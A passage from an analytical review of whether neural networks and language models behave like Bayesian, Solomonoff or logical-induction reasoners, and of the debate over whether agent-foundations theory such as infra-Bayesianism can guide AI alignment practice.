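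The review reports that Mikulik and colleagues trained recurrent networks on coin tosses, got forecasts that matched exact Bayesian ones, and could match the networks' internal states to the running counts of heads and tails that a Bayesian keeps. Genewein and colleagues used coins whose bias changed at unannounced times. Their networks came close to the exact algorithm, including its sudden loss of confidence after a change. Networks trained on one pattern of changes also did worse on another, as the exact algorithm for the first pattern does. Sharing an ideal reasoner's weaknesses as well as its strengths is fairly strong evidence that a network reasons in a similar way. But these experiments used simple sources, and ordinary Bayesian reasoning explains all of the results.

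### Networks trained on random programs

Solomonoff induction is an ideal form of prediction that averages over every computable hypothesis, giving shorter programs more weight. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to teach networks to approximate it by training them on the output of random programs. The programming language had seven instructions and could express any computation. Each program ran for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and could output up to 256 symbols. For comparison, they trained networks on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, and on Markov sources, where the chance of the next bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. They used five types of network in three sizes and trained each one on about 64 million sequences.

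An exact Bayesian predictor exists for the Markov sources, and the largest transformer matched its total log loss. No exact comparison is possible for random programs, because no computer can run Solomonoff induction. The researchers calculated an upper bound on its loss from the length of the program that produced each sequence, after removing redundant instructions. Every type of network had a lower loss than this bound, although none could see the programs. But the bound is loose, because many other programs produce the same output and Solomonoff induction adds all their probabilities together.

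The networks also had more trouble with sequences from longer programs. Solomonoff induction does too, but so would almost any predictor, because longer programs tend to produce more complicated output. Transformers trained on random programs did slightly better than chance on the algorithmic tasks. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) also trains networks on data from random computation, and one participant in the online debate cited it as showing that such training improves text prediction. If so, random programs are useful training data regardless of how the network uses them.

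When Grau-Moya and colleagues tested the networks on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the transformers no longer matched the exact Bayesian predictor, which works at any length, and they failed badly. Recurrent networks called LSTMs did much better. The DeepMind review suggests that the transformers failed because they had not been trained on position markers for such late symbols. This is the reverse of a logical inductor, whose predictions can be arbitrarily bad at first but must eventually become good.

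Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how much squared error a network's forecasts can gain when it imperfectly matches the ideal Bayesian predictor. Let η be the network's average extra log loss relative to that predictor, in bits, summed over a whole sequence. The added squared error is at most a constant times η when averaged over environments in proportion to their prior weights, but it can be as large as a constant times η/w in a single environment with prior weight w.

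To see why, suppose η is 0.1 and one environment, with a prior weight of one in a million, always produces the same sequence of bits, and almost nothing else in the training data starts the same way. A network could recognise this opening and replace its next 100,000 forecasts with "50%". Each replacement adds at most one bit of loss in one training sequence out of a million, so the average loss per sequence rises by at most 0.1 bits. But in that environment the 100,000 forecasts are useless, with a total squared error of 50,000, compared with at most about 14 for the ideal predictor.

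This is a worst case, and real networks need not fail this way. Li and Teng also cover intermediate cases. If no environment is more than C times as common in use as in training, the bound is of order log C + Cη. With η at 0.1, that is about 4 when C is 10 and about 100,000 when C is a million. Low average loss can therefore make a network behave like an ideal reasoner on common tasks, but it guarantees little on rare ones. A logical inductor has to deal with every pattern an efficient trader can find, however rare, so it would need much more than low average loss.

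### Do language models update like Bayesians?

Nobody knows the exact Bayesian forecast for ordinary text, so researchers test language models for properties that any Bayesian should have. One is the martingale property, which means that a Bayesian can't expect its forecasts to drift. Suppose it sees 35 heads in 50 tosses of a coin with unknown bias, and forecasts a 69.2% chance of heads by Laplace's rule. If the next toss is heads, the forecast rises to 69.8%, and if it is tails, the forecast falls to 67.9%. The average of these two figures, weighted by their probabilities, is still 69.2%.

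In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested six models, including Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-4. They gave each model a list of results and had it generate more, each based on everything before it. They repeated this many times and compared the early and late results with those of a reference Bayesian model.

After 50 observed tosses and 25 generated ones, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, though GPT-4 often didn't. With 100 generated tosses, more models failed. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, even on short lists. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a made-up medical task in which the data were phrases about symptoms. In another test, as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 saw more tosses, they became certain about a coin's bias more slowly than a Bayesian would.

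Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. They acknowledge that small errors accumulate on long lists. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step will go wrong at least once in about 22% of lists of 25 and 63% of lists of 100. Accumulated errors can't explain the failures on short lists, but the choice of reference Bayesian might, because it treats the order of the results as irrelevant. People who write out lists of numbers often follow patterns, so an ideal predictor of internet text would give some weight to hypotheses in which order matters, and it could fail the test too. The experiments are good evidence that these models don't treat the data as a statistician would, but weaker evidence against the idea that a model is a Bayesian mixture over kinds of document.

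The DeepMind review replies that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the optimum of training, so the failures show how far real models are from that optimum. This reading is fair, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, because any departure from Bayesian behaviour counts as a shortfall in training.

Later work has tried to describe or reduce the departures. Judging by its title, *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) proposes that models are Bayesian on average but not in each case. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) extends the martingale approach and describes a way to stabilise a model's beliefs that, according to the paper, makes its predictions coherent. If models need this treatment, their predictions presumably aren't coherent without it.

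None of this favours logical induction over Bayes, because predictable drift is evidence against both descriptions. A logical inductor's current prices must also account for any change in its later prices that a trader could predict, though only in the long run.

### Solomonoff induction, logical induction or a prior over circuits

In *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, Young and Witbrock (2024) hypothesize that the networks behind language models approximate Solomonoff induction. In a 2025 online discussion of infra-Bayesianism, a commenter wrote that he usually thought of pretrained models as doing something like Solomonoff induction on their input, with a good choice of prior. He supposed that others would expect something closer to logical induction, and thought the truth was somewhere in between.

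Abram Demski, a co-author of the auction theory of bounded rationality, disagreed, doubting that current language models approximate either kind of induction internally. He instead compared a base model, which has only been pretrained, to a prior over circuits updated on the training data. A circuit here is a fixed arrangement of simple operations with no loops. He added that the circuits favoured by training also do some induction themselves, but that the biases of this induction are harder to describe and its computation must be severely limited.

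The two priors define simplicity differently. A program that squares a number, keeps the remainder after division, and repeats this a million times is only a few lines long, so Solomonoff's prior gives it a lot of weight. The obvious circuit for the same job needs a million copies of the squaring step, so a prior that favours small circuits gives it almost no weight.

The design of neural networks seems to support Demski. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) notes that networks usually have bounded depth or memory, so they can't carry out every computation. A transformer can in principle do so if it generates intermediate text and reads it back, as models do when they reason step by step. The circuit comparison therefore fits a single prediction better than a long chain of reasoning. Even within a single prediction, a network may find shortcuts. Grau-Moya and colleagues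 cite a proof that transformers can reproduce T steps of certain simple machines with a depth of about log T.

There is less evidence on how the comparison applies to gradient descent itself. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite several studies which found that networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions, which would fit a prior over either small circuits or short programs. The DeepMind review reports that learning curves during training resemble those of a Bayesian mixture, but says that its own theory "makes no predictions about training dynamics". A better test would compare how easily a network learns programs of equal length with different running times. If it learned the fast ones much more easily, that would favour the circuit prior.

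The commenter had said that he would try to test his view at ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, that May. He was almost certainly Cole Wyeth, who published such a test in June as his final project there, *LLM in-context learning as (approximating) Solomonoff induction* (Wyeth, 2025). Wyeth used the program generator from Grau-Moya and colleagues to make 10,000 binary sequences, and had GPT-2 models of several sizes predict them without further training. For comparison, he trained one transformer on such sequences for about a tenth as many steps as in the original study, and fitted Markov models to another 10,000 sequences.

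The specially trained transformer did best, by a small margin. All the GPT-2 models easily beat the Markov models, but larger ones weren't consistently better than smaller ones. Wyeth described this as a rushed one-week project and concluded that it was still unclear whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction or do something else that happens to work.

A commenter on the post explained that in almost any flexible system for expressing patterns, simple patterns have more possible descriptions than complicated ones. Even a learner that guessed descriptions at random until one fitted the data would therefore partly agree with Solomonoff's prior. The experiment also couldn't detect logical induction, so it couldn't show that the truth lies in between.

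Supporters of the Solomonoff description also point to compression, because a good predictor can be turned into a good compressor. According to the DeepMind review, Delétang and colleagues found that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on text, compressed image patches to 48.0% of their original size, compared with 61.7% for PNG, and speech to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC. But those figures exclude the model itself, which takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while the test files were only one gigabyte each. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that strong compression doesn't show that a model weights hypotheses by program length. That seems right, since the model could have learned many common regularities that images and sound share with text.

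One reason to describe trained networks as logical inductors is that both have limited time to compute. If a prompt contains a program that would take a billion steps to run, an ideal Solomonoff predictor would have the exact output, but a language model has to estimate it. The DeepMind review describes a similar case in chess, a transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained on 10 million games, with positions scored by a strong chess engine. The network learned to estimate the engine's scores for new positions without running the engine's search, and it played well by using these estimates to choose moves. This resembles a logical inductor's ability to learn patterns in the results of computations before carrying them out. But ordinary curve-fitting would also produce this ability, as long as the results follow a pattern that the network can represent. A more distinctive requirement of logical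 induction is that no efficient trader can keep profiting from inconsistencies between a reasoner's answers.

### Betting against a language model's forecasts

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) took questions about future events, generated logically related versions of them, and had a language model forecast each one separately. For each set of related questions, they calculated the profit a trader could guarantee by exploiting inconsistencies among the forecasts.

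Suppose a model gives an event a 50% chance and gives its negation a 60% chance. At fixed prices, a trader could sell one share of each for $1.10, pay out $1 whatever happened, and keep 10 cents. Paleka and colleagues instead used a market whose prices move as people trade. A trader who moves a price from p to p′ gains ln(p′/p) dollars if the claim is true and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it is false. The trader here moves the event's price to some value q and the negation's price to 1 − q:

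- If the event happens, the trader gains ln(q/0.5) + ln(q/0.4), which is ln(q²/0.2).
- If it doesn't, the trader gains ln((1 − q)/0.5) + ln((1 − q)/0.6), which is ln((1 − q)²/0.3).

These are equal when q is about 0.45, and the trader then makes 1 cent either way. The researchers counted any set of forecasts that allowed at least this much profit as a violation. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but they allow a guaranteed profit of nearly 6 cents.

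They ran ten kinds of check on eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table shows five of the checks. The violation rates are for OpenAI's o1-mini, and the correlations are between the forecasters' average violations and their Brier scores (the average squared error of their forecasts). In each cell, the first figure is for questions from prediction websites and the second is for questions generated from news articles.

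| Check | o1-mini's violation rate | Correlation with forecasting error |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation add up to 100% | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Two wordings of a claim get the same probability | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| A claim is no more likely than what it implies | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| "P and Q" is within the limits set by P and Q | 24%, 23% | 0.68, 0.54 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B) | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |
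| All ten checks combined | – | 0.62, 0.49 |

More consistent forecasters were therefore usually more accurate, and the check on conditional probabilities predicted accuracy best. A second measure of inconsistency, based on statistical noise, gave higher combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. Part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with forecasting error, not far below the combined figures for the trading profits. The number of forecasters was also small. All of them date from 2024, so current systems may violate the checks less often.

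Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer related forecasting questions, then replaced its answers with the prices the trader would have set. This reduced violations of the consistency checks they corrected for, but didn't reliably improve results on other checks or make the forecasts more accurate.

In the worked example, the correction lowers the forecast for the event from 50% to 45% and the forecast for its negation from 60% to 55%. This reduces the total log loss on the two questions whether or not the event happens, but only by 0.01. If the event happens, the forecast for the event itself is worse than before. A forecaster with no knowledge can also be perfectly consistent. Answering 50% to every question passes the first two checks in the table.

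These results are evidence that the outputs of 2024 models were not close to unexploitable, but no finite record of losses can refute that a model is a logical inductor. Corrections also did not carry over to other checks, which is more informative because a market with a few hand-written traders behaves similarly, removing only the errors those traders bet on.

### Why skill at proof is not calibrated belief

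The questions in that study were about events in the world, while logical induction was designed for mathematics. AI systems produced research mathematics in 2026, and none of them is publicly known to contain a logical inductor. This is strong evidence that advanced mathematical ability doesn't require running one.

The proofs a network finds are good evidence of how well it can prove statements, but much weaker evidence of whether it has sensible beliefs about statements it can't prove. Suppose two systems each try the same 100 statements and prove the same 30. Half of the other 70 are true. One system gives each of the 70 a probability of 50%, for a total log loss of 70 bits. The other gives each of them 95%, for a total log loss of about 154 bits. Anyone who looked only at the proofs would think the systems equally good.

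Training a system to produce correct proofs doesn't necessarily teach it to assign accurate probabilities to unproven statements. Those probabilities probably help it decide what to try next, but for that they only need to be in the right order. If one conjecture should get 60% and another 55%, a system that gives them 99% and 98% will still try the more likely one first. Conversely, a forecaster that gives each late digit of pi a 10% chance of being a 7 is well calibrated, even if it can't prove anything interesting.

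A direct test would be to ask a model how likely various claims are before giving it the time or tools to find the answers. The claims could be about the output of slow programs, so that testers could eventually check them all. Scoring only the claims that the model later proved or refuted would reveal little about the ones it couldn't settle, which might be harder in ways that affect its confidence.

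Testers would also need many unrelated claims, since related ones can make even a sensible forecaster look badly calibrated. The programs should follow patterns that weren't in the training data, so that testers can distinguish logical induction from memorised facts about numbers. The test could then measure whether the model's probabilities reflected each pattern before the model had time to run the programs, and whether its quick estimates predicted its later ones.

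### Looking for maximin over a credal set

None of the experiments above found anything that resembles the maximin rule. Ordinary training does little to favor that rule, because log loss rewards a network for matching the frequencies in its training data, and the data always contain some frequencies, even if nobody chose them. For example, if the training data contain urns with every proportion of red balls from 30% to 70%, equally often, a forecast of 50% that the first ball is red has the lowest log loss. Wyeth, if he was the commenter, said he struggled to see how infra-Bayesianism would apply to pure prediction at all.

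Reinforcement learning usually maximises average reward, which doesn't require maximin either. It can still produce cautious behaviour. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −9 and "I don't know" scores 0, an agent that maximises its expected reward will answer only when it is more than 90% sure. Some training methods give more weight to the group of problems on which the network does worst, but in those cases the designers have put the worst case into the objective.

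A researcher could test a model for maximin by asking it to price tickets that pay a dollar if a ball of a chosen colour is drawn from an urn. One urn has exactly 50 red balls out of 100, and the other has between 30 and 70. A maximin agent would pay 50 cents for either colour from the first urn and 30 cents for either colour from the second. But many people also prefer the urn with known proportions, so a language model might be copying that preference from its training text.

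A more unusual prediction follows from the infra-Bayesian update rule. In the earlier example with two models of a coin, an agent using this rule takes action A after heads only if tails would have paid more than 44 cents. That payoff doesn't affect the choice of a Bayesian with fixed weights on the two models, or of an agent that conditions each model separately before applying the maximin rule. A researcher could vary the payoff for tails across many versions of the problem and see whether a network's choice changes near 44 cents. If it did, the network might be updating something like a set of a-measures, or it might have worked out the best plan before the toss and kept to it.

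## Whether a theory can guide practice without supplying an algorithm

Logical induction and infra-Bayesianism could be useful even if nobody runs them as algorithms and no trained network reasons as they describe. Engineers use thermodynamics to design engines, although no engine calculates its own entropy. Defenders hope the two theories will similarly help people understand future AI systems.

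### The argument from clarification

Vanessa Kosoy makes this case in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a status report on her research programme. Its goal is a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, and infra-Bayesianism is only one part of the programme. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Petillo contrasts her approach with the "move fast and break things" style of the leading AI laboratories.

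With its assumptions spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The AI systems that matter most for safety will be agents, which build models of the world and use them to plan.
2. Tests on existing systems can't show by themselves how more capable systems will behave in new situations.
3. A theory of agents could help fill that gap, by identifying what safe behaviour depends on and which test results should carry over.
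4. Such a theory is there to be found, and it is precise enough to apply to real systems.
5. Logical induction and infra-Bayesianism are steps towards it.
6. Researchers can work out enough of it before the systems it is meant for arrive.

If all of this is true, the two theories are worth developing even if nobody ever runs either one as written.

Kosoy expects the theory to deliver proofs, or at least well-supported conjectures, that a particular AI design is safe within a mathematical model. She compares this to cryptography, where engineers can learn from a security proof which assumptions they have to check, even though the proof doesn't help a user who picks a birthday as a password. She also expects theory to make experiments more informative, even if it can't produce numerical predictions on its own. Finally, she expects it to supply useful vocabulary, just as knowing what heat, work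 and entropy are helps an engineer reason about engines even without doing any calculations.

Kosoy also makes a more ambitious argument about any aspect of intelligent agency that we don't understand. An AI that lacks it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AI systems, and an AI that has it for reasons we don't understand probably has the wrong goals. This seems too quick, because people have often made reliable things without understanding why they worked. They made good steel, for example, long before anyone knew about atoms. Kosoy answers that the right goals are a small target, which designers will probably miss if they leave out anything important. But much of the disagreement is about whether designers can hit that target through training and testing, without a complete theory.

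Gelb points out in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that an agent that can rewrite itself needs a model of itself, and that model can't be perfect. So a safety proof that assumes realizability, such as the one for Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, can't simply be extended to an agent that modifies itself. An engineer can use this fact without running an algorithm. Gelb also quotes Kosoy on a real fault of Bayesian agents, that they "have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

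In another example from the status report, an agent at a terminal earns a reward for as long as it is logged in, but it has to guess a password of 20 binary digits. The password takes only about 20 bits to specify, and an agent that knows it can enter it in 20 keystrokes. An agent that doesn't know it will try about half of the million or so possibilities on average, which takes about 10 million keystrokes. So no learner can be guaranteed to learn quickly just because its environment has a short description and is easy to move around in. Kosoy uses the example to rule out a regret bound that might otherwise look reasonable. Researchers can therefore stop looking for that bound, though the argument is ordinary learning theory and doesn't depend on infra-Bayesianism.

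### Kosoy's comparison with information theory

In a 2025 online discussion, Kosoy wrote that researchers have to complete the theory of agents before they can be strongly confident about which approaches to alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend) are promising. A commenter, probably Cole Wyeth, doubted that anyone could complete such a theory, especially soon.

Kosoy replied that she meant "complete" only in the sense that people have completed information theory, which exists and is useful for designing communication systems. Her other example was complexity theory, which studies how much computing different problems require. Its central conjectures remain unproved, but researchers know what computational complexity is and can determine it for many problems of interest. She added that "create" would have been a better word, and the commenter agreed with her explanation.

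This makes the argument more plausible, because a theory of agents could be useful even if it left many questions open. It also sets a standard, since both information theory and complexity theory produced results that people could act on.

### Realism about rationality

In 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether intelligence has a theory of this kind. He compared intelligence with momentum and evolutionary fitness. Momentum has an exact definition that applies to any moving object. Fitness is just as important in biology, but nobody can write down a simple equation for it in terms of an organism's basic traits, because it depends on the organism's whole body, its genes and its environment.

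Ngo called the view that intelligence is more like momentum than fitness "realism about rationality". He listed several ideas that seem natural to people who hold it. One is that any given evidence has an objectively right degree of belief, even for a reasoner with limited computing power. Another is that contradictory beliefs are very bad, even when they have no clear bad consequences. Both ideas are close to the motivation for logical induction.

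His main reason for doubt was that intelligence looks messy in humans, animals and neural networks. He acknowledged that human intelligence works in areas evolution never prepared it for, which suggests some general principle behind it. But an animal can also thrive in a new environment, and that doesn't mean fitness has a simple formula.

Ngo later put the objection more precisely. He argued that researchers could study how intelligence works in existing systems, just as scientists found laws connecting voltage, current and resistance before they knew what electricity was. He thought that work on logical inductors and decision theory was instead about what happens as intelligence increases without limit, and that this limit might make no sense. Similarly, the theory of evolution doesn't define a perfectly fit organism or specify whether it would live forever or have infinitely many offspring.

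Abram Demski replied that he thought rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, but that his case for studying it didn't depend much on this. He argued that biologists were right to want a theory of evolution even though fitness is hard to pin down. He also objected to Ngo's description of logical induction, since the theory is about how the beliefs of reasoners with limited computing power should improve. Ngo answered that if the starting point is an incoherent ideal, making it more realistic won't get very far.

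Demski is right about what logical induction studies, but his reply doesn't address one version of Ngo's worry. Most of logical induction's guarantees hold only over an infinitely long run, so a designer still has to ask what they imply about a short one.

Kosoy also replied to Ngo that biologists do use mathematical models of fitness, and that a general theory can be much simpler than any of the things it covers, just as a theory of planets is simpler than a full description of Earth. Ngo answered that mathematical models of evolution may be true but don't help anyone build a better bird. Kosoy thought cars were a better comparison, because their designers rely on mechanics and thermodynamics, especially to prevent explosions too rare to show up in affordable tests. She also pointed out that someone in the 1960s could have dismissed cryptography as too messy for theory. The security of many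 protocols now rests on a few well-studied conjectures.

Another participant objected that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. The fastest known methods for multiplying large matrices are far more complicated than the schoolbook method, and the best methods of reasoning might be too complicated for anyone to prove much about them. Kosoy replied that people can still define matrix multiplication exactly and study how much computing it requires. This is a good answer, because a theory of intelligence could likewise define what counts as success and how much computing it requires without describing the program that achieves it.

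The discussion didn't settle how much theory has contributed to machine learning so far. Ngo said that computational learning theory had played no important role in the success of deep learning. Kosoy thought it had played a minor one, and gave the example of deep Q-learning. This reinforcement learning method applies the idea behind an older algorithm to neural networks, although the older algorithm's proved guarantees didn't carry over.

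Ngo no longer holds his 2018 position. In the discussion beneath Alex Altair's August 2025 essay on the nature of this research, *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025), Ngo wrote that his position had changed dramatically and that he now endorsed something very close to realism about rationality. When asked to explain, he linked to the closest thing he had written. His change of mind isn't evidence for that view by itself.

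### How many steps separate a theory from a system

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gave perhaps the most practical reason for doubt. People build complicated things in layers, and each layer has to be reliable enough that they can ignore the ones beneath it. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python doesn't think about logic gates, and nobody could design a search engine if they had to.

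Less precise theories can still support conclusions close to their subject. For example, doctors can infer from evolutionary theory that overusing antibiotics will encourage resistant bacteria. But Shah doubted that anyone could build several layers on a theory like that, because the errors add up. If each step has a four-in-five chance of preserving a conclusion, the chance that it still holds after five steps is only about one in three.

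Shah believed, with low confidence, that theories of rationality will always be fairly imprecise and that real AI systems are at least two steps away from them. The first step is from the theory to machine learning, and the second from machine learning to the finished system.

One participant replied that people do build on imprecise theories. Management advice seems to make companies more productive, and political theories of liberty have influenced successful constitutions. Shah counted these as examples of building only one level up. The participant also pointed out that computers keep working when some of their transistors fail. If a component fails 1% of the time, a majority vote among three copies is wrong only about 0.03% of the time, assuming the failures are independent and the voting circuit works. So a theory can support further layers if its users know how large its errors are.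 Shah said he would be surprised if theories of rationality came with useful limits on their errors, since most theories of how deep networks generalise don't.

Infra-Bayesianism handles this better than most theories do, because its hypotheses can give ranges, as in the delivery robot example. But someone has to show that the ranges are right, and the theory provides no way to do that for a language model. Its regret bounds measure how far an agent can fall short in a stated mathematical problem, but not how much that problem differs from the real one.

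The commenter in the 2025 discussion doubted that learning results for environments without traps would bear on building a safe agent from a language model, because real agents can take irreversible actions. Another critic objected that Kosoy's requirements, like those of several other theorists, seem to be the same whatever architecture, algorithms and training data go into the first very powerful systems. Defenders regard this generality as a strength, but it also means that the theorists still have to connect their requirements to any particular system.

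### Theory before experiment

Altair describes his field as neither quite mathematics nor quite science. *Agent foundations* explains that pure mathematicians don't need their axioms to reflect anything real, while scientists test their theories with new predictions. Altair found it hard to think of how experiments would be relevant to his work. A commenter replied that researchers use experiments to find out whether a mathematical framework corresponds to anything.

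Defenders in the same discussion cited Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation in 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. Researchers likewise developed much of the theory of quantum computing before they had quantum computers. The critic answered that theories developed this way succeeded only because scientists later tested and corrected them, and discarded the ones that failed.

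Both sides can be right. The historical examples show that a theory can come first, and the critic argues that it eventually has to produce something people can check. Another critic compared the field to string theory, which describes conditions physicists can't currently create. Altair said he did want to make testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and the critic asked to see some.

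### What Shannon's limits told engineers

Information theory produced results almost immediately. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that every noisy communication channel has a capacity, a maximum rate at which it can carry information reliably. Suppose a line flips each bit with 11% probability. An engineer could send every bit 25 times and have the receiver take a majority vote, which would bring the error rate below one in a million but make the message 25 times as long.

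The capacity of this line is

1 + 0.11 × log₂(0.11) + 0.89 × log₂(0.89) ≈ 0.5

so just over two transmitted bits for each bit of the message are enough to make errors as rare as the engineer likes. With fewer than two, reliable communication is impossible. Shannon's proof showed that good codes existed without providing a practical one, and practical codes that came close to capacity appeared only in the 1990s.

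In the meantime, engineers knew that repeating every bit was far from the best they could do. They knew which targets were impossible and could measure how far any proposed code was from the limit. They also had a design rule, which was to encode long blocks of data together instead of protecting each bit separately. To use all this, they only had to measure the error rate of the line.

Complexity theory helps in a similar way. An engineer who learns that a planning problem is NP-hard can stop looking for a fast exact method that works in every case and look for approximations or easier special cases instead.

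### Whether either theory has produced anything comparable

Both theories have produced limits and something like design rules. The table compares the most relevant ones with Shannon's.

| Result | What it tells a designer | What the designer needs to know first |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon's channel capacity | The highest reliable rate, and that a code can approach it | The line's error rate |
| No computable deadline covers every sentence a logical inductor prices | Not to expect a general guarantee of how soon its prices become good | Nothing further |
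| Infra-Bayesian decision-estimation coefficient | Whether average regret can fall at a reasonable rate | A complete list of hypotheses and actions in mathematical form |
| Slow learning for some hypotheses that are inequalities | To state known facts as equations where possible | The number of dimensions and the shape of the hypotheses |
| Infra-Bayesian update rule | To keep track of what the agent would have earned in situations that didn't happen | The agent's full plan |

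The decision-estimation coefficient comes closest to guiding practice without supplying an algorithm. Like channel capacity, it separates problems that an agent can learn from ones that no algorithm can learn at a reasonable rate, whether or not anyone has an efficient program. But there is a wide gap between its upper and lower bounds, while Shannon's meet. It also measures performance against a guaranteed value, which is a weaker benchmark. Nobody seems to have calculated it for a system that engineers were trying to build. Doing so would require a mathematical description of every hypothesis, whereas engineers could measure the error rate of a telephone line in an afternoon.

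The update rule also offers practical guidance, but this guidance is not entirely due to infra-Bayesianism, since Gilboa and Schmeidler's equivalent rule is much older.

Logical induction has less to offer here. An engineer can avoid its limits on speed by settling for a weaker requirement, as in defensive forecasting. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy objects that it converges slowly, requires an impractical amount of computation, and concerns only beliefs, not whether an agent achieves its goals. It also learns from a fixed sequence of theorems and doesn't use what it has learned to improve how it learns. She would prefer an agent that chooses which programs to run, because it could look for the facts it needs, though she allows that logical induction might have a role in such an agent.

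Elsewhere in the report, Kosoy says that a theory on the right track should be rich, connect with other bodies of knowledge, explain things and be useful in practice. Infra-Bayesianism does fairly well on the first two, with its links to bandit theory, robust planning and economics. There is still little evidence that it is useful in practice. Shannon's first paper on information theory contained its central result, but that may be an unusually demanding standard, since a communication channel is much simpler than an agent.

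### Whether the theory can arrive in time

Even a correct theory won't help if the systems it is meant for arrive first. In 2023, with most of the work still to be done, Kosoy was fairly optimistic that her programme would lead to a solution to alignment, but she wrote that it was "much harder to say whether the solution will arrive in time".

Her plan begins with solving the main foundational problems, then moves from simplified models to more realistic ones. One of the later stages is a model that developers could conceivably implement if they had a hundred years and all other work on AI capabilities stopped. The practical system comes only after that, and it might be based only loosely on the mathematics. In a later review of her own report, she wrote that one of the foundational problems was still very much open, namely how to describe hypotheses in a way that is both expressive enough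 for the real world and feasible to compute with.

Kosoy's direct reply to the timing objection is that there may be more time than critics think. In the 2025 discussion, the commenter considered a scenario with only about two years left. Kosoy agreed that no method was likely to reduce the danger much in that time, but thought it more likely than not that more than 15 years remained. The disagreement is therefore partly about forecasts, and anyone who expects very powerful systems within a few years should give her programme much less weight than she does.

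Shah doubted that a theory of rationality would be ready in time to affect real systems. Demski replied that he was pessimistic about this too, but even more pessimistic about making AI safe without such a theory, so he worked on the assumption that there would be time. This is a reasonable way for one researcher to choose a project, but it gives little reason for confidence to someone who thinks ordinary methods have a fair chance of working.

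The choice also depends on who is making it. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, a theorist writes that one more person would generally do more good by helping to slow AI development than by working on theory. The theorist chose theory anyway, because of a particular talent for it.

More recent replies involve automation. One reviewer of Kosoy's report noted that many people want AI systems to do alignment research, and suggested that her open problems should be among those systems' main tasks. Another reviewer liked the agenda but thought some of this theoretical work was overrated compared with approaches that rely on automated research. AI systems can now produce research mathematics, which makes the first suggestion more plausible than it was in 2023. They could prove theorems about agents quickly, and software could check the proofs. But someone would still have to judge whether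 the definitions describe the systems people are worried about.

Designers can use a theory's vocabulary and its warnings about false assumptions before the theory is finished, and they can already use the point about self-modifying agents. This weakens the timing objection, but it also means claiming a smaller benefit, because a proof that a powerful system is safe would be worth much more than better vocabulary.

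### What Kosoy won't discuss in public

The public record may also be incomplete. In 2025, the commenter suggested that a practical version of infra-Bayesianism would probably modify how developers train language models. Kosoy said she didn't want to speculate publicly about heuristic implementations because she thought spreading such ideas could be hazardous.

Her 2023 report had already given a similar reason for not putting more effort into the theory of deep learning, which was that a breakthrough might make AI systems more capable. She asked researchers who were working on it to withhold results if necessary. Shah also mentioned a policy on hazardous information at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

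A lack of published implementations is therefore weaker evidence than it would be in most fields. Suppose someone initially gives a 20% chance that a useful implementation of infra-Bayesianism exists. If researchers would publish it 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 5%. If caution reduces that publication rate to 40%, the chance falls only to about 13%. These numbers are invented, but finding nothing counts against the theory unless its supporters would never publish.

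Kosoy's remark is also narrow, since she declined to speculate about heuristic methods and didn't claim to have one that worked. Other people can build on the published papers without her help, as Aryal and his colleagues did in their 2026 program, and they have found no large practical advantage so far. Her remark also doesn't affect the evidence about logical induction, whose algorithm has been public since 2016.

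Withholding results weakens the argument from clarification too. If the most practical ideas stay private, outsiders can't check whether the theory led to them or whether they work. The commenter accepted Kosoy's decision but said the conversation could then make no meaningful progress on that point.

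## What a usable descendant would have to provide

A usable descendant of either theory would run at the scale of current machine learning and keep a stated part of the theory's guarantee. No published method seems to do both yet, but the failures so far make it fairly clear what such a method would need.

### Requirements for a descendant of logical induction

| Requirement | Minimum standard | Sign that it is missing |
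|---|---|---|
| A learnable class of tests | Training can find a profitable bettor if the class contains one | The forecaster passes familiar checks and fails new ones |
| Cheap price-finding | Setting prices costs no more than an ordinary training step | The advantage disappears when a baseline gets the same computing budget |
| A finite-time guarantee | A stated limit on winnings after a stated number of questions | New bettors keep winning at the same rate however long training lasts |
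| A rule for choosing questions | The rule beats a random choice of what to work on | Extra thinking time helps no more than random calculations would |

Testing prices against every efficient trader takes far too much computation, and hand-written traders catch only the mistakes that someone anticipated. A small neural network could learn to bet instead. It would take as input a claim, the forecaster's price and perhaps some related claims, then output the number of shares to buy. Training would reward it for profit.

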